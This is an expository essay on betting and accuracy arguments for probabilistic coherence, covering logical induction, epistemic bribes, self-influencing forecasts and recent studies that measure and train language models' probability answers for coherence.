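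This also removes the conflict with self-knowledge. Another of their theorems shows that a logical inductor learns whether its current prices lie in a given range, except when they are very close to the range's ends. So the reasoner can know that her price for B is about 50 cents without knowing whether it is below 50 cents. With a threshold of 80 cents, the calibration theorem implies that if the proportion of true sentences converges, her price is slightly below the threshold on about four days in five.

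However, a price near 50 cents is far from the ticket's value on any given day, because the ticket is worth either a dollar or nothing, depending on the exact price. A trader that bought a ticket at every price below 50 cents and sold one at every price from 50 cents up would make about 50 cents a day forever. The criterion excludes this trader because its orders jump at 50 cents instead of varying continuously with the price. A trader with continuous orders that sells at exactly 50 cents must also sell at slightly lower prices, where the sentence is true and selling loses money.

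This restriction weakens logical induction as a justification. The best reason for ignoring powerful traders was fairness to a reasoner with less computing power, but checking whether a price is below 50 cents takes almost no computing power. A better defence is that no prices would be safe from a trader who switches from buying to selling at 50 cents, so losing to that trader doesn't reveal a mistake the reasoner could have avoided. That is reasonable, but it means working out which losses are avoidable before treating any loss as evidence of a fault. The restriction could also represent a bookmaker who can read prices only with a small random error. His average order would then vary continuously with the price, even if he tried to switch from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents.

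The logical inductor's answer is also less accurate than Caie's. Its prices for B and not-B both tend to 50 cents, so its total Brier score is about 0.50 a day. A rival could keep the same price for B and price not-B at a dollar when B costs 50 cents or more, and at zero when B costs less. It would score about 0.25, but its price for not-B would also jump when the price of B crosses 50 cents.

### Bribes

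In the same year as Caie's paper, Hilary Greaves described several cases in which adopting a belief changes what is true. In the version of the hardest case given in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (Konek and Levinstein 2017), Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten has a 1 − x/2 chance of coming out to play.

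If Emily believes her eyes, x is 1 and each of the ten has an even chance of coming out. The best she can do is to have a credence of 0.5 in each, which gives her a total Brier score of 2.5. If she can persuade herself that there is nobody in front of her, all ten will come out. She can be certain that they will, and her score is 1, all of it from her one false belief. In general, if her credences in the ten match the chances, her expected score is 1 + 3x − 1.5x², which is lowest when x is 0. (With four children in the summerhouse instead of ten, believing her eyes and denying them would tie.)

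Emily can be coherent whether or not she takes this "epistemic bribe". The case is troubling because it seems that, to be as accurate as possible, she should deny what is in plain view.

Konek and Levinstein reply that an action is good if it makes the world match what someone wants, while a belief is good if it matches the world. They illustrate this with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a man shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If "butter" is on the list and the man puts margarine in his basket, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes "butter", the mistake is in the record.

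Konek and Levinstein therefore assess a state of belief separately from the act of adopting it. If Emily has taken the bribe, she knows that certainty about all eleven children would fit the world perfectly. But she also knows that if she adopted those credences, each of the ten would have only an even chance of coming out, and her expected score would be 5. So taking the bribe is the act that produces the most accuracy, but it leaves her in a state she can see is wrong. They hold that epistemic rationality is about states.

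This reply has a gap. After taking the bribe, Emily is certain that nobody is in front of her, so by her own credences she expects a perfect score. To avoid this, Konek and Levinstein add a principle that someone who knows the chances should use them, instead of her own credences, to estimate how accurate a state is. They concede that the principle isn't fully general, since one could invent a case that rewards false beliefs about the chances themselves.

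They also write that their treatment extends to Caie's case. Applied to the lamp, it rejects (0.5, 1), because a reasoner with those credences can tell that the lamp will be off, so a credence of 0 in B would fit the facts better. But it also rejects every other credence in B. If hers is below 0.5, for example, she can tell that the lamp will be on, so a credence of 1 would fit better. This seems to describe her predicament accurately, but it doesn't help her choose a credence.

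Joyce and Pettigrew, in separate papers from 2018, instead accept that accuracy sometimes favours incoherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates their view with a mind reader who controls whether A is true. If a person's credences are 0.99 in A and 0.005 in not-A, the mind reader makes A true. Otherwise he makes A false if her credence in A is above 0.5, and true if it is not. The incoherent pair has an inaccuracy of 0.000125, while every other pair has an inaccuracy of at least 0.25. Joyce and Pettigrew apply dominance only where adopting a credence doesn't affect what is true, and they agree that the incoherent pair is the only rational choice here. Joyce also requires that a person still favour her choice on the supposition that she has made it. On their view, the argument for probabilism still holds for propositions about rain or the digits of pi, but not for all propositions.

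Both ways of assessing accuracy seem necessary. We assess an act by the accuracy it produces when we use Good's theorem to decide whether to finish a computation. But something is also wrong with Emily's belief that nobody is in front of her, and the accuracy she gains elsewhere doesn't fix that.

In *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, Caie is not certain that these cases refute the view that people should maximize expected accuracy. He thinks that if a simple theory gives sensible answers in enough ordinary cases, its odd results might be discoveries. His main objection is more worrying for a bounded reasoner. To calculate the expected accuracy of adopting a credence, she needs opinions about how adopting it would affect what is true, and there may be effects that she lacks the concepts to consider. Unless she is certain that none of these will occur, the expected accuracy is undefined.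 The view then implies that all credences are permissible, that none are, or that they can't be assessed.

### Forecasts that influence events

Public forecasts influence events in less contrived ways. For example, a newspaper that predicts a run on a bank may help to cause one. Suppose that publishing a forecast of p makes the chance of some event 0.2 + 0.5p. A forecast of 0.4 is then self-confirming, because it makes the chance 0.4. But the expected Brier score for this event is 0.2 + 0.1p, which is 0.24 for a forecast of 0.4 and 0.20 for a forecast of 0. A forecaster who wants the best (lowest) expected score should therefore report 0, although she knows that the event will then have a one in five chance of happening.

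If q is the chance that results from her forecast, her expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The first term is lower when the event is easier to predict, and the second is lower when her forecast is closer to the chance. Reporting 0 instead of 0.4 lowers the first term from 0.24 to 0.16 and raises the second from 0 to 0.04.

A trader would profit at a price of 0, since one in five tickets would pay a dollar. Buying a ticket at price p earns 0.2 − 0.5p on average, so only a price of 0.4 leaves nothing to gain by buying or selling.

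A bettor's edge usually corresponds to a possible improvement in accuracy, but here it does not. At a price of 0, the trader has an edge of 0.2 per ticket. If the chance stayed at 0.2, moving the forecast to 0.2 would lower the expected squared error by 0.04. But publishing 0.2 raises the chance to 0.3, so the expected squared error rises from 0.20 to 0.22. If the forecaster keeps moving to the latest chance, her forecasts go to 0.3, 0.35, 0.375 and so on towards 0.4, while her expected squared error rises towards 0.24.

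The lamp is an extreme case of the same kind. The chance that it will be on jumps from 1 to 0 when her credence reaches 0.5, so no credence is self-confirming. If the chance varies continuously with the forecast, Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one self-confirming forecast, and there may be many. In another of Greaves's cases, Bob is about to leap across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Every credence he could have is self-confirming, and no trader could profit from any of them, but only 0 and 1 give him a perfect score.

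In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that the best-scoring forecast is usually not self-confirming. They have in mind both human experts and AI systems that only make predictions. They prove that, for every strictly proper score, forecasts could affect an event in such a way that the only self-confirming forecast scores worse than some other forecast. They also prove that if the influence of forecasts on the event is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth influences, the probability that the best forecast is self-confirming is zero, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

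How far the best forecast can be from the resulting chance depends on how much the forecast influences that chance. Let L be the most that the chance can change per unit of change in the forecast. For a single event and the Brier score, the gap between the best forecast p and the resulting chance is at most L times the distance from p to 1/2. In the example above, L is 0.5 and p is 0, so the gap can be at most 0.25, and it is 0.2. If publishing p makes the chance 0.28 + 0.3p instead, 0.4 is still self-confirming, but the best forecast is 0.325. The chance is then about 0.378 and the expected score is about 0.238.

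Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues also simulated forecasts about five possible outcomes, with randomly generated linear influences. In the 948 runs that finished, the best forecast was on average 0.100 away from the resulting chances and 0.152 away from the self-confirming forecast, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences. These are toy models, so the figures are little guide to how large the errors would be in practice, but they suggest that large gaps don't require a specially chosen example.

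With two outcomes, a different score can make the gap as small as one likes, but it penalizes some errors far more heavily than others of the same size. If L is 0.5 and the permitted distance is 0.01, the scores constructed by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues penalize errors near two thirds about 360 times as heavily as equal errors near one half. These researchers prove that any score with such a guarantee has a similar imbalance, which grows exponentially as the permitted distance shrinks. With three or more outcomes, no score can make the gap arbitrarily small.

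Their alternative is to change what the forecaster optimizes. If she treats the current chances as fixed and reports whatever would score best against them, a self-confirming forecast is the only kind she has no reason to change. The corrections from 0 towards 0.4 followed this rule. Some learning algorithms also lead to self-confirming forecasts, as do prediction markets in which each trader has little influence on the price. A trader who could move the price could also affect the event, and would have to take that into account.

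This approach requires a bounded reasoner to know less. A small trader needs to know only the chance at the current price, whereas a forecaster who maximizes her expected score needs to know what the chance would be after every forecast she might publish. Caie later objected that people often have no opinions about what those chances would be.

If several forecasts are self-confirming, someone still has to choose among them. In an example from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, readers' reactions to a newspaper's forecast of a bank run make 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 all self-confirming. No small trader could profit from any of the three. Repeated corrections lead to 0.1 from any starting point below 0.6 and to 0.9 from any starting point above it. The expected Brier score is 0.09 at both 0.1 and 0.9, so the two forecasts are equally good by that measure, even though the bank will probably survive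 if the newspaper publishes 0.1 and probably fail if it publishes 0.9.

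## Language models whose forecasts can be bet against

A language model is a program that has learned to continue text, and people increasingly ask these models how likely things are. Their answers are numbers between 0 and 1, so a researcher can treat them as betting prices and calculate how much a bookmaker could be sure of winning. The bookmaker's role from the earlier cases can be filled, without real money, by a short computer program that anyone can run.

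Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models on forecasts of stock returns. They picked 50 trading days between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each day, giving 100 "stock-days". For each stock-day they showed the model the stock's last 60 daily returns, measured in standard deviations, and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges: below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and above 1. These ranges can describe 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, such as "between −1 and 1". Each question went to a separate session, so the model never saw its other answers.

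In one particularly incoherent set of answers, the model gave a probability of 0.4000 to one range, 0.3833 to the range next to it, and 0.8167 to the two ranges together. The first two numbers should add up to the third, but they add up to 0.7833. A bookmaker who may stake a dollar in total buys a ticket on each single range and sells one on the combined range. Each ticket pays a third of a dollar if the return falls in its range. The two purchases cost 26.11 cents and the sale brings in 27.22 cents. If the return falls in the combined range, the bookmaker collects on one ticket and pays out the same amount on another, and otherwise no ticket pays. The profit is 1.11 cents either way.

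With 14 events, the bookmaker finds the best bets by solving a linear program, which means maximizing a quantity subject to limits that are simple sums. As in the voting example, the profit per dollar staked equals the distance from coherence, since changing each of the three answers by 0.0111 makes them coherent.

### A hundredfold difference in losses

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, but the bookmaker could still guarantee an average profit of about 0.2 cents per dollar staked against it. The guaranteed profit was at least 0.1 cents on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 1 cent on six. The models gave four decimal places, so rounding accounts for at most 0.005 cents of the profit. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, lost almost 20 cents per dollar. Someone who answered 0.5 to all 14 questions would lose 25 cents, because she would pay a total of 50 cents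 for four tickets that each pay 25 cents if they win, and only one can win.

Accuracy varied much less. The models' average Brier scores, where lower is better, ran from 0.197 to 0.216. Someone who ignored the data and gave the four ranges equal probability would always score 0.214, slightly better than the worst model. The range is narrow partly because next-day returns are so hard to predict that even an excellent forecaster can't do much better. Small incoherences also reduce accuracy very little. Correcting the three answers in the example is sure to lower their total Brier score, but only by about 0.0004.

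Even so, the betting measure and the Brier score put the models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would mean exactly the same order). The betting measure is better at telling models apart. It separated 101 of the 105 possible pairs by more than sampling error could explain, while the Brier score separated only 32. Some of the models may have seen the relevant stock prices in training, which would make them look more accurate than they are.

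### Coffee and phone batteries

Andrews and Sarkar used GPT-OSS-120B to study how the wording of a request affects coherence. They added short remarks from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way". Most of the seven remarks made the answers significantly less coherent, and some increased the bookmaker's profit about tenfold. The largest increases came when the person said they felt optimistic, and when they said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70%.

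Suppose a number in a remark moves every answer a tenth of the way towards 0.7. The answers for the four ranges will then add up to 1.18 instead of 1, and a bookmaker can make at least 4.5 cents per dollar.

The remark about a gut feeling is not a completely fair test, though, because the person reports a 70% hunch about an event in one session and a 70% hunch about its opposite in another. A forecaster who gives any weight to hunches has different evidence in each session and can't know about the other session. Mentioning a phone battery at 70% also made the answers less coherent, even though the battery level is not evidence about the event.

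Telling the model how many of the last 60 returns fell in each range made its answers more coherent, but naming the company or adding a news headline made them less coherent. Telling it to count the returns in each range itself and then adjust the result by judgment also made them less coherent, perhaps because it adjusted differently each time. Its answers were also less coherent when questions linked two stocks or several days, even when the number of questions stayed the same.

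Averaging five answers to each question helped only a little, since the model gave the same answer all five times for 95% of the questions. But when the model received all 14 questions in one request, the bookmaker's profit fell almost to zero, about what rounding would produce. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) similarly found that language models' beliefs often broke the laws of probability across separate conversations, but that stronger models were mostly coherent within a single dialogue.

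So the model can make these answers fit together when they are all in its context. Its position is a little like that of Elga and Rayo's crossword solver, who knows the word but can't think of it. The bookmaker has no more information about stocks than the model, and the logic is much easier than computing a digit of pi, so his only advantage is that he sees all the answers. Even a forecaster with no memory of earlier sessions could remove that advantage by estimating the same four probabilities in every session and adding up the ones the question requires.

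### Does incoherence reveal inaccuracy?

Researchers also found incoherence in older models. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) asked GPT-4 and three weaker models about pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. The probabilities of "A" and "B but not A" should add up to the probability of "A or B". On average, the models' answers for the first two added up to more than their answer for "A or B", as people's do. Larger models made smaller errors of this kind, but none was fully coherent.

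Zhu and Griffiths suggest that these answers resemble coherent probabilities shifted towards one half. Suppose each answer is 0.1 plus 0.8 times a coherent probability. The answers for "A" and "not A" will still add up to 1, so checking only statements and their negations won't reveal the error. But the answers for "A" and "B but not A" will add up to 0.1 more than the answer for "A or B". In Andrews and Sarkar's example, the answers for the parts add up to less than the answer for the whole, so this shift can't be the only source of error.

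Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measure incoherence with a different kind of bet. A trader who moves the price of a statement from p to p′ earns ln p′ − ln p if it is true, and ln(1 − p′) − ln(1 − p) if it is false. If a forecaster gives a to X and b to not-X, the most that the trader can be sure of earning is

−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

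For credences of 0.6 and 0.6, the trader's sure profit is 0.041. The total logarithmic penalty falls by exactly this amount when the credences move to 0.5 and 0.5, so the trader's sure profit equals the forecaster's sure gain in accuracy. The measure is also more sensitive near 0 and 1. Credences of 0.5 and 0.6 and credences of 0.89 and 0.01 both miss a total of 1 by 0.1, but the profits are 0.010 and 0.057 respectively.

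"Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters" applied ten checks to forecasters built on eight models from 2024, using questions from prediction markets and news articles. OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, gave probabilities for a question and its negation that were at least as inconsistent as 0.5 and 0.6 in more than half the cases.

Less consistent forecasters also tended to have worse Brier scores. With all ten checks combined, the correlation was 0.62 for the market questions and 0.49 for the news questions. The strongest correlations for a single check, 0.92 and 0.71, came from testing whether the probability of "P and Q" equals the probability of P times the probability of Q given P. The check on negations was a much worse predictor of Brier scores, with correlations of 0.60 on one set of questions and −0.36 on the other.

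Part of this correlation arises because better models are better at most things. The error rate on MMLU, a general test of knowledge, also correlated with the Brier score, at 0.55 for the market questions and 0.38 for the news questions. The consistency checks therefore add some information, but less than the headline figures suggest.

Comparing different answers from the same model avoids this problem. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, did so with seven newer models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In one question, several news sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close. The correct probability that it will is 0.307, and the correct probability that a certain newspaper is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the newspaper is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless, and

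0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each of these probabilities separately, then compared the model's direct answer about the plant with the answer implied by its other probabilities. For the two models just named, the direct and implied answers differed by less than 2 percentage points on average. Measured in log-odds, the discrepancy for Claude Haiku 5.5, the least coherent model, was about 4.5 times as large as GPT-6.1 Sol's. Models that reasoned at greater length were no more coherent.

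Within every model, larger discrepancies were associated with larger errors (rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62). Some of this is arithmetic, since two numbers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. A large discrepancy is therefore a good reason to distrust an answer, even before anyone knows the outcome, but it doesn't show how to improve it. The implied figure was closer to the truth than the direct answer only 39% to 49% of the time, depending on the model.

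### Correcting answers after the fact

Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair forecasts. They took a question, generated logically related ones, put them all to GPT-4o-mini, and replaced its forecast with the one that the trader in their measure would have set. Doing this with negations reduced the inconsistency between questions and their negations from 0.036 to 0.012, and repeating the correction reduced it to 0.004. But the first correction also made the forecasts less accurate, raising the Brier score from 0.185 to 0.204, and less consistent on the check that involves conditional probabilities.

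This is consistent with the theorem that for any incoherent credences, some coherent ones are more accurate in every world. The theorem is about total accuracy over all the statements, while this Brier score counts only the original question. Suppose the model gives 0.9 to X and 0.5 to not-X. The correction averages the 0.9 with the 0.5 that the second answer implies for X, giving 0.7 for X and 0.3 for not-X. If X is true, the total squared error falls from 0.26 to 0.18, but the squared error for X alone rises from 0.01 to 0.09, so the forecast is worse for someone who cares only about X.

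Corrections based on other checks did better. Using a paraphrase of the question improved the Brier score to 0.176, and using the event's probabilities if some other event happens and if it doesn't improved it to 0.172. Paleka and colleagues conclude that consistency corrections do not reliably improve accuracy. The corrections can also be expensive. Using all ten checks takes 49 requests to a model for each question, and repeating the corrections to a depth of four would cost about $2,500 per question even with a cheap model.

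Dragonevskiy got a similarly mixed result from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. Moving its answers to the nearest coherent ones raised the share of correct answers by 8.5 percentage points for statements paired with their negations, but lowered it by 3.3 points for pairs of answers to the same question in different forms.

The share of correct answers can fall even when the Brier score improves. Suppose a statement is true and the model gives it a probability of 0.6 in one form and 0.2 in another. Changing both answers to 0.4 lowers the total squared error from 0.80 to 0.72, but it also lowers the number of correct answers from one to zero, because only the 0.6 was above one half.

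### Training a model against a bookmaker

Another approach is to change the model itself so that its answers are coherent without correction. Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training won't achieve this, however much text a model learns from. Suppose that 80% of authors who write in English assert some statement, while 80% of those who write in Russian deny it. A model that perfectly predicts such text will give the statement a probability of 0.8 when asked in English and 0.2 when asked in Russian. A bookmaker can then buy a ticket that pays a dollar if the statement is true from the model for 20 cents in Russian, and sell it back for 80 cents in English.

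One might reply that the model has done nothing wrong, since the language of a text is evidence about who wrote it. Dragonevskiy accepts this, but points out that when a user simply asks in the language she prefers, her choice of language is no evidence about whether the statement is true. The model's two answers are therefore sensible predictions of text but poor advice to her.

Dragonevskiy had decided in advance to stop the project if the first experiment's median guaranteed profit was below five cents per dollar in all four models tested, which had between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. (Dragonevskiy calls these experiments pre-registered, but the criteria were in dated files on the author's own computer, not in a public registry.) No model's median exceeded 2.4 cents. Dragonevskiy accepted that the result met the condition for stopping, but then looked more closely at the data.

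The median did not reflect large losses on particular kinds of question. The bookmaker made an average of 15 cents per dollar from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and six cents from the 7-billion one, by betting on differences between their answers to a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. The larger model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities but not about which of two mountains is higher. A later check showed that it gave nearly every answer a probability close to 0 or 1. This explains some of its apparent coherence, because a model that always gives such extreme probabilities can pass many consistency checks without being accurate.

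Dragonevskiy then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on true and false facts, and in some runs added a penalty equal to the bookmaker's profit. For a statement and its negation, the penalty is half the difference between 1 and the sum of the two answers. For two question formats, it is half the difference between the answers. On new statements, the median loss on negations was 0.003 with the penalty and 0.331 without it. The average loss between formats fell from 0.094 to 0.043.

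But about half of the penalized runs collapsed. Some gave 0.5 to everything, and others gave extreme probabilities that agreed with one another but had little to do with the truth. Neither pattern gives a bookmaker a sure profit. The penalized models were also 7.3 percentage points less accurate on average, which failed one of the criteria set in advance. The result for question formats failed another, because the runs with and without the penalty overlapped too much.

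Dragonevskiy next added a Brier term, which penalizes squared error on statements whose truth is known, and did ten runs. This time the results met every criterion, and the penalized models got slightly more facts right than the others (85% against 83%). Eight of the ten runs were stable, exactly the number required. Dragonevskiy had also reduced the weight on the betting penalty and kept the best version from each run, so the Brier term may not account for all of the improvement. But four runs with the original weight did not collapse either.

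It would be simpler if the Brier term were enough by itself, since incoherent answers are always less accurate than they could be. A later experiment tested this by leaving out the betting penalty:

| What training rewarded | Median loss on a statement and its negation | Mean loss between question formats |
|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | 0.282 | 0.116 |
| Correct facts and a low Brier score | 0.118 | 0.137 |
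| Correct facts, a low Brier score and no sure losses | 0.0015 | 0.041 |

The Brier term more than halved the losses on negations but did not reduce disagreement between formats. In principle it should discourage that too. If a model gives a and b to the same statement in two formats, changing both answers to their average lowers the total squared error by (a − b)²/2, whether or not the statement is true. For answers of 0.4 and 0.6, this is only 0.02, whereas the betting penalty is 0.1. As the answers get closer, the gain in accuracy shrinks much faster than the betting penalty, so training on accuracy only weakly discourages small disagreements. This is probably part of the reason the disagreement remained, though the experiment doesn't establish it.

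### Larger models and a bookmaker that learns

The same settings worked less well on a model with 7 billion parameters. Losses on negations disappeared, but losses between formats fell by a factor of 1.9, short of the required 2. One of the four runs collapsed, getting only 51% of the facts right, and another narrowly missed the standard for stability, so the criteria for accuracy and stability weren't met either. Dragonevskiy later tried a smaller betting penalty and, separately, a larger Brier term. All four of these runs were stable, but two runs of each kind show little more than that the problem may be fixable.

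The method also worked on Phi-3.5, a model from another family, where it halved the losses between formats. It partly carried over to a wording of "not" that had never appeared in training. In these experiments, Dragonevskiy told the bookmaker which statements were logically related. In a further test, the bookmaker was a small neural network that had to find good bets among decoys. It learned to put about 75% of its stakes on genuine opportunities, up from 50%, and the model trained against it became about as coherent as before. This bookmaker is closer to the traders in logical induction, which also have to discover their own bets, although it still chose from a short list.

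None of this gives a model new knowledge. As Dragonevskiy says, no bookmaker who relies on logic alone can make money from a coherent believer in a flat earth.

### What a test without outcomes can establish

Andrews and Sarkar make the same point with a perfectly coherent forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. On their 14 questions, someone who is always certain that the return will be in the top range never loses anything to the bookmaker. But on each day that the return falls outside that range, she gets eight of the 14 answers completely wrong and has an average Brier score of 0.57, far worse than any of the models' scores.

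The betting test has the advantage that nobody has to wait for the outcome. Andrews and Sarkar also asked for the chances of a stock's return on a single day two, five and ten years ahead. They could immediately calculate the sure profits, which were between 0.7 and 0.8 cents per dollar, but the Brier scores for the ten-year forecasts won't be available until 2035. Accuracy dominance shares this advantage, since one can also calculate a guaranteed improvement in the Brier score without knowing what will happen. Telling the dogmatist from a good forecaster does require outcomes.

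The economist Isaiah Andrews (2026) defends such tests more generally in *Revealed Rationality*. Andrews points out that de Finetti's theorem works in both directions, so if the linear program finds no sure profit, no further test of the same answers could show that they break the laws of probability. Answers can, however, pass a list of separate checks and still break those laws, as the three credences about how Ann, Ben and Cal voted showed.

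However, the guarantee covers only questions someone has asked, and the linear program needs one constraint for each possible world. Four days' returns allow only 256 worlds, but thirty unrelated yes-or-no questions allow more than a billion.

Andrews proposes using the sure loss in training as well as in evaluation, perhaps with a second model to search for questions that expose incoherence. He says it should supplement other training signals, not replace them, and Dragonevskiy's collapsed runs illustrate why. Training on accuracy can also improve coherence. Andrews cites a 2025 study in which Nikhil Chandak and colleagues rewarded a model for forecasting real events well and found that it also did better on the consistency checks of Paleka and colleagues. Together with Dragonevskiy's results, this suggests that accuracy is a safer training goal than coherence, and that a betting penalty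 is useful for the disagreements that remain.

Anyone testing a model for coherence also has to decide which of its answers belong to the same forecaster. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, since there is no obvious reason why its answers as a weather forecaster should agree with its answers as a character in a novel. But he counts it as a violation of coherence if the model, within one role, gives different answers to two descriptions of the same problem.

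### Are the answers beliefs?

The original betting argument was about a person's degrees of belief, and a number that a language model prints may not be a degree of belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models 500 cases in each of three areas, including decisions about testing patients for kidney disease, and made 16 different requests about each case. Some requests asked for a probability, while others asked for a decision or offered a bet. To test for a degree of belief, the researchers assumed that a single hidden number lay behind all 16 answers, estimated it from some of them, and used it to predict the rest.

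This worked well for the most capable models. The predictions put pairs of cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time, and the stated probabilities measured the hidden number fairly well. It seems reasonable to call that number a degree of belief, at least for predicting what the model will do. But if a stated probability is only a measurement, a small incoherence may be an error in the measurement rather than in the belief.

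Weaker models fit this picture less well. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave small models decisions such as whether to offer academic support to a struggling student. If unnecessary support costs 100 and failing to prevent a dropout costs 1,000, one should offer support whenever the chance of a dropout is at least 100/1,100, or about 9%. The models often acted against the probabilities they had just stated, and changed those probabilities when the costs changed, even though the facts about the student stayed the same. Training them to keep their earlier probability and take the action it implied made them much more consistent. The training never used the real outcomes, so it made the models act on their beliefs without making those beliefs more accurate.

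The probabilities a model states may be incoherent even if they guide its decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision-maker can truthfully report beliefs that don't form a valid probability distribution. So a model's answers may still be its beliefs even if betting on them would guarantee a loss.

An investor who trusted the three answers in Andrews and Sarkar's example would pay up to 81.67 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the outcome falls in the combined range, but only 78.33 cents for two tickets that together pay exactly the same. Ramsey's complaint about valuing one thing at two prices applies to her, regardless of what happens inside the model.
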